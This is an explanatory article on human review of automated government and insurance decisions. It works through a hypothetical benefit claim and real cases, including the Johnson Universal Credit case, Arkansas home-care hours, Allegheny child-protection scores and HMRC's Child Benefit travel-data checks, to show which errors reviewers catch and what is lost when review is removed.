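# Human review of rule-based automated decisions: what it catches and how it is lost

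## What is human review of an automated decision?

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines a case a computer system has processed and can change the outcome. The term ordinarily refers to a check made before the outcome takes effect. People usually call a later check an appeal or an audit. Benefit agencies, tax offices, insurers, employers and online platforms all rely on human review to some degree to catch their systems' mistakes.

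Many of these systems are simple. Rule-based automation applies fixed instructions to recorded data to produce a decision or a flag, using a data match, a threshold or a points formula, for example. Software may also do only part of the work. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee counts it as automation when software makes the decision or an interim one, recommends one to an official, guides the official through the facts and the law, or gathers some of the facts. A letter signed by an official can therefore communicate a decision that software largely made.

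*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a long-standing conflict between two duties of public officials. They must treat everyone alike, which calls for rules, and also respond to each person's circumstances, which calls for discretion. Software helps with the first duty, and governments add human review in the hope of preserving the second.

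Researchers disagree about whether reviewers mainly correct automated errors or mainly add new ones. Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, argues instead that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, and that their presence therefore gives the system undeserved legitimacy.

### One claim, from data to appeal

Suppose a school cook named Dana receives a monthly housing benefit that shrinks as her earnings rise. She earns £900 a month and has declared it. In March the school's payroll office runs late, so her March wages reach her bank on 2 April and her April wages on 30 April.

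First, the school reports both payments to the tax authority, which sends the benefit agency a monthly file of who received how much and on what date. The file has no field for the weeks in which the person did the work. Next, the agency's software matches the Dana in the tax file to the Dana in the agency's records by name, date of birth and national insurance number. A rule then flags any claim where reported earnings for a calendar month exceed declared earnings by more than a fifth. It flags Dana's claim because the reported £1,800 is double the declared £900.

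The system turns the flag into a decision to suspend the benefit and recover a supposed overpayment for April. This is an adverse decision, meaning one that takes away or refuses something. Overnight the system prints a notice giving Dana 30 days to send payslips and bank statements. The money stops on the next payment date, which may fall before the notice arrives. If Dana objects, she can ask the agency to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal.

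The tax data was accurate, the match found the right Dana, and the software calculated correctly. The outcome is still wrong because the correct outcome depends on the period the wages covered, which the rule leaves out. This makes Dana's a context-sensitive case.

This order of events occurs in practice. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used travel records to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and it wrote to claimants to ask for proof of residence, in some cases with a 14-page letter of over 70 questions.

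### Four places for a person

An official could meet Dana's case at four points in the pipeline.

The most thorough arrangement is for a person to check every decision before it takes effect. For example, an official opens the file, sees two payments from one employer in April and none in March, and phones the payroll office. This is usually called "human in the loop". In a benefits example from the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), the system extracts data from an applicant's documents, cross-checks it and drafts a resolution, and then an employee decides and signs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this person a gate, because no decision is issued until the person acts. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become, because the term refers to the person's place in the process and not to how well they check.

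Checking everything is also slow and tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

An agency can instead let the system settle ordinary claims alone and pass only unusual ones to an official. Choosing which cases go where is called routing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes a version of this for welfare. The system should alert an official, and where necessary hand over the case, when income records conflict with declared income or when there are signs of undocumented hardship. Dana's claim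 would reach a person under that routing, but not if the system referred only debts above £1,000. Someone has to anticipate what makes a case unusual. A rule with no field for pay periods cannot flag a claim because of them, and the EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases when nobody has built a mechanism for it.

In a related arrangement, often called "on the loop", the system goes ahead by default and an official can step in. Baum and Laux compare this official to a switch. If the official is off sick or overloaded, the suspensions go out anyway, whereas with a gate the cases would wait.

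A supervisor further removed from individual decisions can watch totals and samples, a position some people call "over the loop". They might notice that suspensions tripled in May, pull fifty files and discover the late payrolls. The fix then protects everyone whose payments the rule would have wrongly suspended next, including people who would never have complained, but it comes too late to keep Dana's May payment going.

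The last place is the appeal. A reviewer there sees the case only because Dana brought it.

The loop labels are unreliable, so it is safer to ask what the person can do. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for the exceptions-only arrangement, while the Spanish portal uses it for an employee who signs every decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the phrase to the control of machines, where a controller receives sensor readings and sends instructions back to the machine. Most decision systems have no such return path. They object that people now use the phrase to reassure, much as they use "green" on packaging, without explaining what the human does or whether it helps.

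Baum and Laux draw a better dividing line, based on whether the person can intervene before this particular output takes effect. On their account, reviewing a batch of decisions held for a week still counts as live oversight, but reading a log an hour after the letters went out does not. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), on public benefits in the United States, also considers the reviewer's power. It describes oversight as actual power to intervene, up to suspending the system or ending its use. In Dana's case, meaningful review needs a reviewer with the authority, information, time and skill to reach a different result.

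### Before the decision or after it

If an official phones the payroll office before the suspension, correcting the mistake takes the agency perhaps ten minutes and Dana never hears about it. If the only check is an appeal, Dana has to work out what the letter means, find the payslips, persuade the payroll office to provide a written explanation, and wait, while short of the rent. The burden of proof also moves from the agency, which had to establish an overpayment before the decision, to Dana, who has to disprove it afterwards. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients from tax data, worked this way. In the Royal Commission's words, quoted in Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*, officials could act on the data "although unconfirmed by the employer or the recipient", and recipients had to account for any discrepancy.

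The classic legal statement of the point, the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), predates all of these systems. New York welfare recipients challenged a procedure that already included several stages of human review. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree before aid could end. On request, a more senior official would review the file along with a written statement from the recipient. The full in-person hearing came only after aid had stopped, and recipients who won received the aid they had missed.

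The Court held that this was not enough and that the hearing had to take place before aid was stopped. Stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and back pay does not undo that harm. Someone who is trying to find money for food is also badly placed to challenge a welfare office. The hearings held after aid stopped also ran late. State rules called for a hearing within ten working days of a request, but lawyers conceded at oral argument that officials did not keep to the time limits.

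The officials objected to the cost of prior hearings, which take staff time and let some ineligible people go on receiving money until their hearing. The US Supreme Court accepted that this burden was real but found that the recipient's interest outweighed it. It also accepted that government may stop some other benefits before holding a hearing, but welfare was different because the recipient had nothing else to live on. The argument for a prior hearing is therefore weaker when the person depends less on the payment.

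US law now applies similar reasoning to data matches. Under the Privacy Act, as published by the Department of Justice, an agency generally may not cut a federal benefit because of a computer match until it has independently verified the information, notified the person and allowed time for a reply. Where applicable, the agency must also verify the period when the person actually had the income, which is the fact that would have saved Dana. However, the statute exempts several uses of matching, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*.

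Checking eligibility before stopping payments protects the claimant's income, but it can still leave the claimant with much of the work of proving eligibility. When HM Revenue & Customs restarted its Child Benefit checks in March 2026, the National Audit Office reports, it gave claimants a month to prove they were eligible before suspending payments.

### Rules and learned models

Dana's claim failed on a rule that a person wrote and anyone with access could read. With a learned model, developers supply past cases, such as a hundred thousand old claims with the overpayments marked, and the software derives its own formula for scoring new ones. Dana might then receive a risk score of 0.83 that can't be traced to any single line of code. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that systems of this kind behave less predictably than hand-written ones and tend to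 inherit biases from their data.

A predictable rule can still do harm. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Robodebt Royal Commission called the scheme's automation "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them. A rule makes the same mistake every time, so every worker whose school pays late keeps getting the letter Dana got. But a reviewer who understands one of these cases understands them all, and a single change to the rule can fix them. A reviewer can seldom learn as much from one odd score produced by a learned model.

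The EDPS treats both kinds as automated decision-making, and much of the evidence about reviewers applies to both. Authority, time, workload, access to the file and the design of appeals are features of the office, whatever software it uses. With either kind, reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

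Findings that depend on the system's accuracy need more care when applied to rule-based decisions. Wilson and colleagues summarise a 2024 review of over a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse overall than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance when the AI alone outperformed the people and raised it when it did not. Whether a reviewer improves on a benefit rule will also depend on how good the rule is, so the size of the effect in those studies can't be assumed to hold for benefit rules. Results about confidence scores, or about explanations of a model's reasoning, mostly concern learned models.

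### Counting the errors

Suppose the agency runs 10,000 claims through its earnings match in a month and someone later finds out the truth about each one, though in practice nobody does this.

| | Claims with an overpayment | Correctly paid claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the claim | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Rule passes the claim | 150 | 9,450 | 9,600 |
| Total | 450 | 9,550 | 10,000 |

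The 100 claims in the top row, including Dana's, are false positives, which the rule flagged even though they were paid correctly. The 150 below are false negatives, overpayments that the rule missed. The rule wrongly flags only about 1% of correctly paid claims, but a quarter of its flags are wrong because correctly paid claims are much more common than overpaid ones.

An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the system's result with a different one. Suppose reviewers check all 400 flags before any money stops and override 75 of them, of which 60 were false positives and 15 were correct flags. The total of 75 then includes 15 new mistakes as well as 60 corrections. Those corrections cover 60% of the 100 wrong flags the reviewers saw, but only 24% of the 250 claims the rule got wrong, because the reviewers never saw the 150 overpayments it passed.

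If there are no reviewers, only appeals, all 400 claimants lose their payments, 40 of them appeal, and 32 win. The reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that are overturned, is 80%, while the error rate among the suspensions is still 25%. Even if all 32 winners deserved to win, another 68 people lost money they were entitled to and never got it back.

Real figures can look similar. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, insurers often require approval before they will pay for treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of them, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed,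 so about 9% of all denials were reversed at least in part. The share that was wrong could be far higher if many people with good cases did not appeal. It could also be somewhat lower because, as KFF notes, some reversals may only mean that the first request lacked the right documents. The figures do not separate automated denials from those made by staff.

Reversal rates also depend on how the appeal works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. These figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the 67% does not show that the rate fell from the year before. Part of the gap between the markets may arise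 because, in Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review appeals more carefully before rejecting them.

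## What does a reviewer catch that a rule misses?

The earnings rule gave the wrong result in Dana's case even though nobody misapplied it. Philosophers have long argued that any general rule will sometimes do this, however well drafted. Aristotle gave the classic account in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. Laws have to be general, but on some subjects no general statement is right every time, so lawmakers write for the usual case, knowing that the law will be wrong in others. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker, because the problem comes from how varied practical life is. His remedy is equity, which means correcting the law in the particular case by deciding "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". On this view, a reviewer may depart from the rule only to complete the lawmaker's work, not to replace it.

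More careful drafting can't remove the problem, as H. L. A. Hart explains in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges "open texture". People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they miss. Whoever banned vehicles decided that a quiet park mattered more than letting cars in, but never considered whether it mattered more than letting a child use an electric toy car.

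A park keeper who sees the toy car can stop to think about whether the rule applies. A programmer has to decide beforehand which recorded values count as a vehicle, or as earnings for April, and the software then gives every case a definite answer, even when the answer is open to doubt. Hart warned against fixing a rule's meaning in this way because it settles future questions "in the dark".

Some errors arise even when a rule's wording is clear. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts a reply to Hart by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which some patriots want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the ban should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Similarly, Dana's two payments were plainly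 earnings received in April, but they were not evidence of an overpayment.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) supplies the usual terms. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. The article uses the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which keeps some responsible younger people off the road and lets some irresponsible older ones onto it. Likewise, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

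Schauer also explains what an organisation gives up by letting people correct its rules. If officials drop a rule whenever it gives a bad result, it is only a rule of thumb. On this account, a true rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even where it fits badly, and an organisation may want that to limit what each official can decide. Officials can also take a middle course, looking for the best decision overall but counting the value of having a rule among the considerations. Correcting the two kinds of misfit takes different amounts of power, since admitting the guide dog seems a smaller assertion of authority than extending the ban to bears. By the same reasoning, a benefits reviewer can more easily justify cancelling a debt than imposing one that no rule provides for. Schauer cautions that this depends on which official mistakes one thinks are worse.

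### Five kinds of error

A reviewer has to look at different things to find different kinds of errors in automated decisions. The examples below all come from Dana's imaginary agency.

| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or mismatched data | The match attaches another woman's wages to Dana's claim | A conflict between records in the file, or a question to Dana |
| A proxy that fails in this case | The rule uses the date of payment to stand for the month of work | An odd pattern in the file, which Dana or her employer can explain |
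| A relevant fact with no field on the form | Dana has moved out for three weeks because her flat flooded | Contact with Dana, or a note from an earlier call |
| Two correct rules that interact badly | Wages arrive early before a weekend, but the benefit month does not move | Several months of the file, read together |
| A rule that misstates the law | The software counts a kind of pay that the statute exempts | A comparison of the rule with the statute |

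A reviewer who works only from the file can catch an error only if something in the file looks odd. If it shows one person working for two employers in different cities on the same days, that suggests a bad match. Two equal payments four weeks apart suggest a late payroll. Robodebt used income averaging, which treated a year's pay as if it had arrived evenly, and payslips could show that this was a poor proxy for actual income. But if the tax authority's record contains a typing error and the agency has no other record of the wages, the file will look consistent and the reviewer will have no reason to doubt it.

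Facts that the form has no field for are harder to catch, because only the claimant may know them. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's well-known example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but the prediction fails because that person has a broken leg. Dana might not know that her flood matters, so the reviewer has to explain what the agency suspects and ask an open question. The agency would miss the flood again if it sent her another form with the same boxes.

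Calling Dana helps least when the rule misstates the law. She can truthfully say that she received the sick pay and that her employer reported it correctly. Unless she or the reviewer knows that the statute exempts sick pay, the call will only confirm the wrong result.

### Two salaries in one month

The English Court of Appeal decided a real case close to Dana's in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). It concerned Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. The system recalculates each claimant's payment every month, using the wages employers report to the tax authority. Each claimant's month, known as an assessment period, starts on the same day of the month as their first claim.

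Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. In 2018, 31 March was a Saturday and 30 March was Good Friday, so she was paid on Thursday 29 March. The assessment period from 28 February to 30 March contained two salaries, and the one from 31 March to 29 April contained none.

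Johnson's low payment one month and high payment the next did not cancel out because of the work allowance, an amount that some claimants can earn each month before their benefit falls. Her allowance was £192, and she lost 63p of benefit for every pound she earned above it. She earned £472 a month, and her maximum benefit was about £950.

| | One salary | Two salaries | No salary |
|---|---|---|---|
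| Wages counted | £472.00 | £944.00 | £0 |
| Work allowance used | £192.00 | £192.00 | £0 |
| Wages that reduce the benefit | £280.00 | £752.00 | £0 |
| Reduction, at 63% | £176.40 | £473.76 | £0 |
| Benefit paid | £773.60 | £476.24 | £950.00 |

Over two ordinary months Johnson would receive £1,547.20 in benefit. If both salaries fell in one month and none in the other, she would receive £1,426.24 for the same earnings. The difference of £120.96 is 63% of the allowance she could not use in the month without a salary. A claimant with this pay pattern had four such months in 2018 and would have lost about £484, close to the £500 a year that Johnson described to the court. *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers's commentary on the case, gives a yearly loss of £1,168 at the 2020 rates, but that is the total of four unused allowances of £292. The benefit actually lost would be 63% of that total,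 or about £736.

The swings also caused harm. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant and another of the four claimants, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and used a food bank. The health service paid its staff on the last working day of the month, so Claire Woods gave up the career she had trained for and took a secretarial job at a livestock auction with a more convenient payday.

An official who looked at two months of wage records could have spotted the problem without speaking to anyone, but two courts disagreed about whether the official could lawfully have corrected it. The lower court held that the department had misread its own regulation and should have made an adjustment when wages clearly belonged to another period. On that reading, the software applied the law incorrectly. The Court of Appeal held that the regulation did require the department to count wages when they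 arrived, but it still ruled against the government because no reasonable minister would have refused to make an exception for such a common, predictable and harmful result. On this reading, the software followed the regulation, and an official who did the same would have reached the same bad result.

For some claimants, the fault could count as a data error. Tax authority guidance told employers who paid early because of a weekend or holiday to report the normal payday. If employers had done so, people with a contractual payday on the last day of the month would have avoided the problem, but those like Johnson, whose contracts specified the last working day, might still have had it.

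The department's main defence was that correcting cases by hand would defeat the purpose of an automated system. It estimated that each claimant would take an hour and a half of staff time, with a high risk of mistakes, and said that a change of job could undo the fix. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants, so correcting each case once would have taken 127,500 hours. That workload is a good reason not to rely on reviewers here, but it does little to justify leaving the problem alone. Weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, and Lady Justice Rose did not accept that programmers could not program the system to recognise two similar salaries and move the second into the next period. The department estimated that changing its calculator would cost at least £7.35 million.

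Officials had considered something similar in 2012, when they told a minister that the system might flag large changes in earnings for staff to investigate, but the final design left this out. After the judgment, the government chose to change the rules. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* describes legislation of October 2020 that lets the department move a reported wage payment into a different assessment period.

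### Home care hours in Arkansas

Johnson's problem was visible in the wage records, but in Arkansas the clearest sign of trouble was in people's homes. The state pays for carers to help disabled and older people with tasks such as washing and getting out of bed, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by lawyers who sued the state over the programme, describes how the state set the hours of care. From 2013 a nurse visited, asked more than 280 questions and decided how much care the person needed. From 2016 the nurse asked the same questions, but a set of algorithms sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. The algorithms were a long flowchart that did not learn from data and used only about 60 of the answers.

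Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The state's review in May 2016 found that 47% of the people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. The claimants in a later lawsuit put their average loss at 43%, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), but they had severe disabilities and were not a sample of everyone on the programme.

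A cut in hours does not prove an error, since the nurses may have been generous or inconsistent. State officials argued that the old method invited favouritism and that many people's hours had gone up. The Arkansas Department of Human Services adds that federal officials approved the new programme understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the challenge, replied in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that before 2016 the nurses had combined an electronic assessment with their own discretion.

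Two faults in the software are easier to judge. The Markup (2020) reports that the company that installed the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The company's president admitted that the cerebral palsy fault was a coding mistake. The diabetes fault, which arose because the company used a version of the algorithm that left diabetes out, is more disputed. Brant Fries, the health researcher who developed the system, reported to the state that the omission had adversely affected about 19% of beneficiaries. But he did not regard it as an error, and he called the choice between the two versions very marginal. New York used the same version as Arkansas.

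The faults began to emerge during a federal trial in 2016. De Liban asked Fries, who was testifying, to work out from one client's assessment which group she belonged in. Fries's answer differed from the software's. The state's lawyer then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours. It had taken a lawsuit and the inventor of the method, working from the client's answers, to find the mistake. Senior officials in the department had testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no colleague who could explain it.

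The nurses didn't understand it either, but they had a different way of noticing that something was wrong. Someone in Dobbs's bedroom can see that she can't get out of bed alone, and can work out that 32 hours will leave long gaps, without knowing that the software has mishandled her diagnosis. A home visit can therefore catch a bad result before anyone knows its cause, if the visitor still has the power to change it.

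Visiting the person doesn't help if the assessor only fills in boxes. De Liban found an assessment that recorded no foot problems because the client was an amputee. The answer was literally correct but useless as a measure of how much help the client needed.

In the later state court case, a judge ruled in May 2018 that the state could not use the algorithm until it adopted the rule properly, because the original public notice had not explained how significant the change was. The ruling did not depend on either fault, and it did not establish whether the nurses or the flowchart set better hours.

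### When the score itself is wrong

These cases show that a person could have seen certain errors, but not how often people do. A fault in a child protection system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers measure this. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the county's hotline, where staff decide whether to "screen in" a call about possible abuse or neglect, which means a social worker will investigate.

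In August 2016 the county gave its call workers a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. Two statistical models use public records to estimate how likely a child is to enter care outside the home later, or to be the subject of another call. The tool displays the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for out-of-home care reaches 18, it marks the call as a "mandatory screen-in", although a worker can close the case with a supervisor's approval.

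The county later discovered that some of the models' inputs had been wrong because database queries had returned zeros instead of details of a family's history. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the scores workers saw and what they did. The data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

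The workers were clearly using the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but chose different ones. With the tool, they screened in 71% of the calls that should have had a mandatory label, up from 58%.

Workers also resisted many of the tool's mistakes. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. They screened in calls that should have had a mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even when the out-of-home score was more than 12 points too low.

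Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Workers chose not to investigate 34% of all the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, and 43% of those that should not have had the label, so most families with a wrong label still faced an investigation. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, so 43% is not strictly the share of errors that workers caught. Below the highest band of scores, the researchers found no clear sign that workers were correcting overestimates at all.

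The researchers judged whether a score was wrong by comparing it with the one the models would have given with correct inputs, which is still only a prediction. Their one check on what happened next was whether the county offered services to the family. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, it did so for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had picked out families who needed help. The data don't show how many such families they turned away, because nobody investigated those calls.

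Several advantages explain much of the workers' success. They heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, where the family's history was often correct even though the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The researchers could not separate the effects of these advantages and left open whether staff hired later would do as well. A reviewer whose screen shows the same faulty inputs the system used would have had much less information for spotting an error.

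The tool's lack of explanation may also have helped. It displayed a score without the inputs behind it, so anyone who wanted to know about the family had to look at the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have led workers to discover the fault, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop looking, but they couldn't tell which from their study.

People in other jobs may resist different mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. The Allegheny workers did best on scores that were too low, where following the tool could leave a child in danger. People may check hardest for the mistake they most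 fear making, but two studies are weak evidence for that. The Allegheny tool was also a learned model, so its percentages can't be applied to a benefit rule. The more useful finding is that staff could often correct a bad output when they had independent access to the facts.

### Errors that look normal

Reviewers notice cases that look different from the others, so an error that affects every case in the same way doesn't stand out. Suppose a statute exempts sick pay from earnings but the agency's software counts it. Every file with sick pay will then show a smaller benefit. The reviewer can check the sum, find it correct and approve it, and after a hundred such files the unlawful result will look normal. Asking the reviewer to check more carefully won't help if checking means comparing the decision with the software's rule.

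Johnson's case came to light through people who could see the effects from outside. No one at the jobcentres had warned the four women that their claim date could cost them money. Woods's sister also received Universal Credit, but her assessment period began on the 15th and she had no such trouble. Comparing the two households revealed something that neither woman's file would have shown alone. Even then, the legal fault was hard to identify. The women's lawyers had not argued that the department was misreading its regulation. The lower court's judges raised the point themselves, and the Court of Appeal then disagreed with them, so a benefits official with a queue of cases could hardly have settled the question.

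Reviewers can also correct individual cases without fixing the cause of the errors. In Allegheny, workers made up for many wrong scores, apparently without realising that the database queries were failing. Their corrections helped individual families, but the tool kept producing wrong scores.

In Arkansas, comparing hours before and after the change for everyone with diabetes might have revealed a pattern that no single home visit could. The department told a court that it did not regularly keep statistics on how many people's hours the new system had cut. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the department also admitted losing the data it had used to set each group's hours.

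## What happens to errors when the review is removed?

Allegheny's call workers could correct bad scores because they still had the caller's account and the county's records. Organisations that removed a check also provide evidence of its value. None of the four cases below was an experiment. Each organisation changed other things at the same time, so the effect of removing the check has to be separated from the other effects in the before-and-after figures.

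### A payroll check moves to the end

From March to December 2024, HMRC piloted a search for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. It sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which compared them with airline data and identified 4,262 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Airlines supply these data before departure, so the data include people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such case, a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

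Before HMRC contacted anyone in the pilot, experienced staff looked up the matches in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and tax. Someone who still drew a wage from a British employer had probably not emigrated. The lookup took some judgement because staff had to allow for gaps in pay, workplace pensions, employers who might have posted the person overseas, and company directors, whose payroll entries are weak evidence of where they live. According to the National Audit Office, the check removed 527 people, about 12% of the original matches, and their payments continued as normal.

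For the full rollout, which began in August 2025, HMRC moved this check to the end of the enquiry, by which time it had stopped the claimant's money. It had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were delayed, so it used temporary staff and decided the check was too complicated for the temporary staff to do at the start of the enquiry. The people running the project agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025. No single senior official was responsible for the project, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

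HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave MPs a slightly different reason in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). He said the move was meant to streamline the process, and that staff had wrongly judged that it would have no material effect. The two accounts could both be true, since reducing the need for scarce staff is one way to streamline a process.

Officials still decided every suspension. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making to open enquiries, stop payments or end entitlement. The process still had what Baum and Laux call a gate, but the officials there no longer had the payroll evidence that would have pointed to a different answer in thousands of cases.

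### What the audit's percentages measure

By October 2025 HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in all of them. The National Audit Office's comparison with the pilot, as of April 2026, looks like this:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
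| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the payroll check did not cause the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people the check cleared. Moving it affects whether someone loses money before HMRC clears them, but it doesn't change whether they live in the UK.

Other changes probably lowered the share. As complaints increased, HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some ineligible people may have been accepted as a result. The payroll check that HMRC eventually ran was also simplified and favoured the claimant.

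The travel data had changed too. The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered the previous five years. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer window can pick up people who left and returned long ago, and even parents whose child was born after their time abroad.

The longer forms probably pushed the figure the other way. The pilot's form had 14 questions, while travellers to the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) now faced 73. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so an eligible parent who gave up on the form would count as ineligible. The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later reversed. HMRC first described nearly three-quarters of pilot enquiries as non-compliant, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the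 Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). The audit's figure is 61%, and the reversals probably explain the difference.

A better measure of the payroll check's effect is the share of suspended claimants who were eligible. In the pilot, HMRC suspended 3,656 claimants, of whom 1,411, or 39%, were eligible. In the rollout, at least 14,156 of the 23,794 were eligible, or 59%. Had HMRC run the payroll check first and cleared the same 5,327 people, it would have suspended 18,467 claimants, of whom at least 8,829, or 48%, were eligible. On these figures, running the check late accounts for a little over half of the rise. It doesn't explain the 39% in the pilot, when experienced staff handled the cases and the check was in place.

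The figure of 5,327 is uncertain. At the pilot's rate, the stricter check would have cleared only about 3,000 of the rollout's cases. But some people had already proved their eligibility with paperwork, and a payroll lookup at the start might have spared them that. In *Child Benefit*, a Treasury minister's answer to an MP, Tomlinson (2026) says that HMRC could not completely separate the two groups.

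Northern Ireland is a clearer case of a bad rule. Residents often fly out from a UK airport and return through Dublin and across the land border, so the Home Office has no record of their return. Marks (2026), in a September letter to the Treasury Committee, reports that 744 (90%) of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants under enquiry were eligible. Another HMRC official had told MPs that the pilot probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. This explanation is not very convincing, because if the pilot's error rate there was anywhere near 90%, 140 cases were plenty to show it, provided someone looked at them separately.

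### Three counts of the people affected

HMRC's running totals of eligible claimants caused confusion of their own.

| End of month | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, as later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 |

Marks gave MPs the October and December totals, and the November total comes from Tomlinson (2025), *Child Benefit*. The corrected figures are in Marks's September letter. Dunton (2026), *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, presented the December total as the number of payments resumed, although Marks had described it as the number of people confirmed eligible.

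HMRC later found that the 17,048 figure included cases it had assessed for risk but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The figure therefore cannot be reconciled with the 14,156 in the audit and is best ignored. By late July 2026, Marks's count was about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with around 100 cases open.

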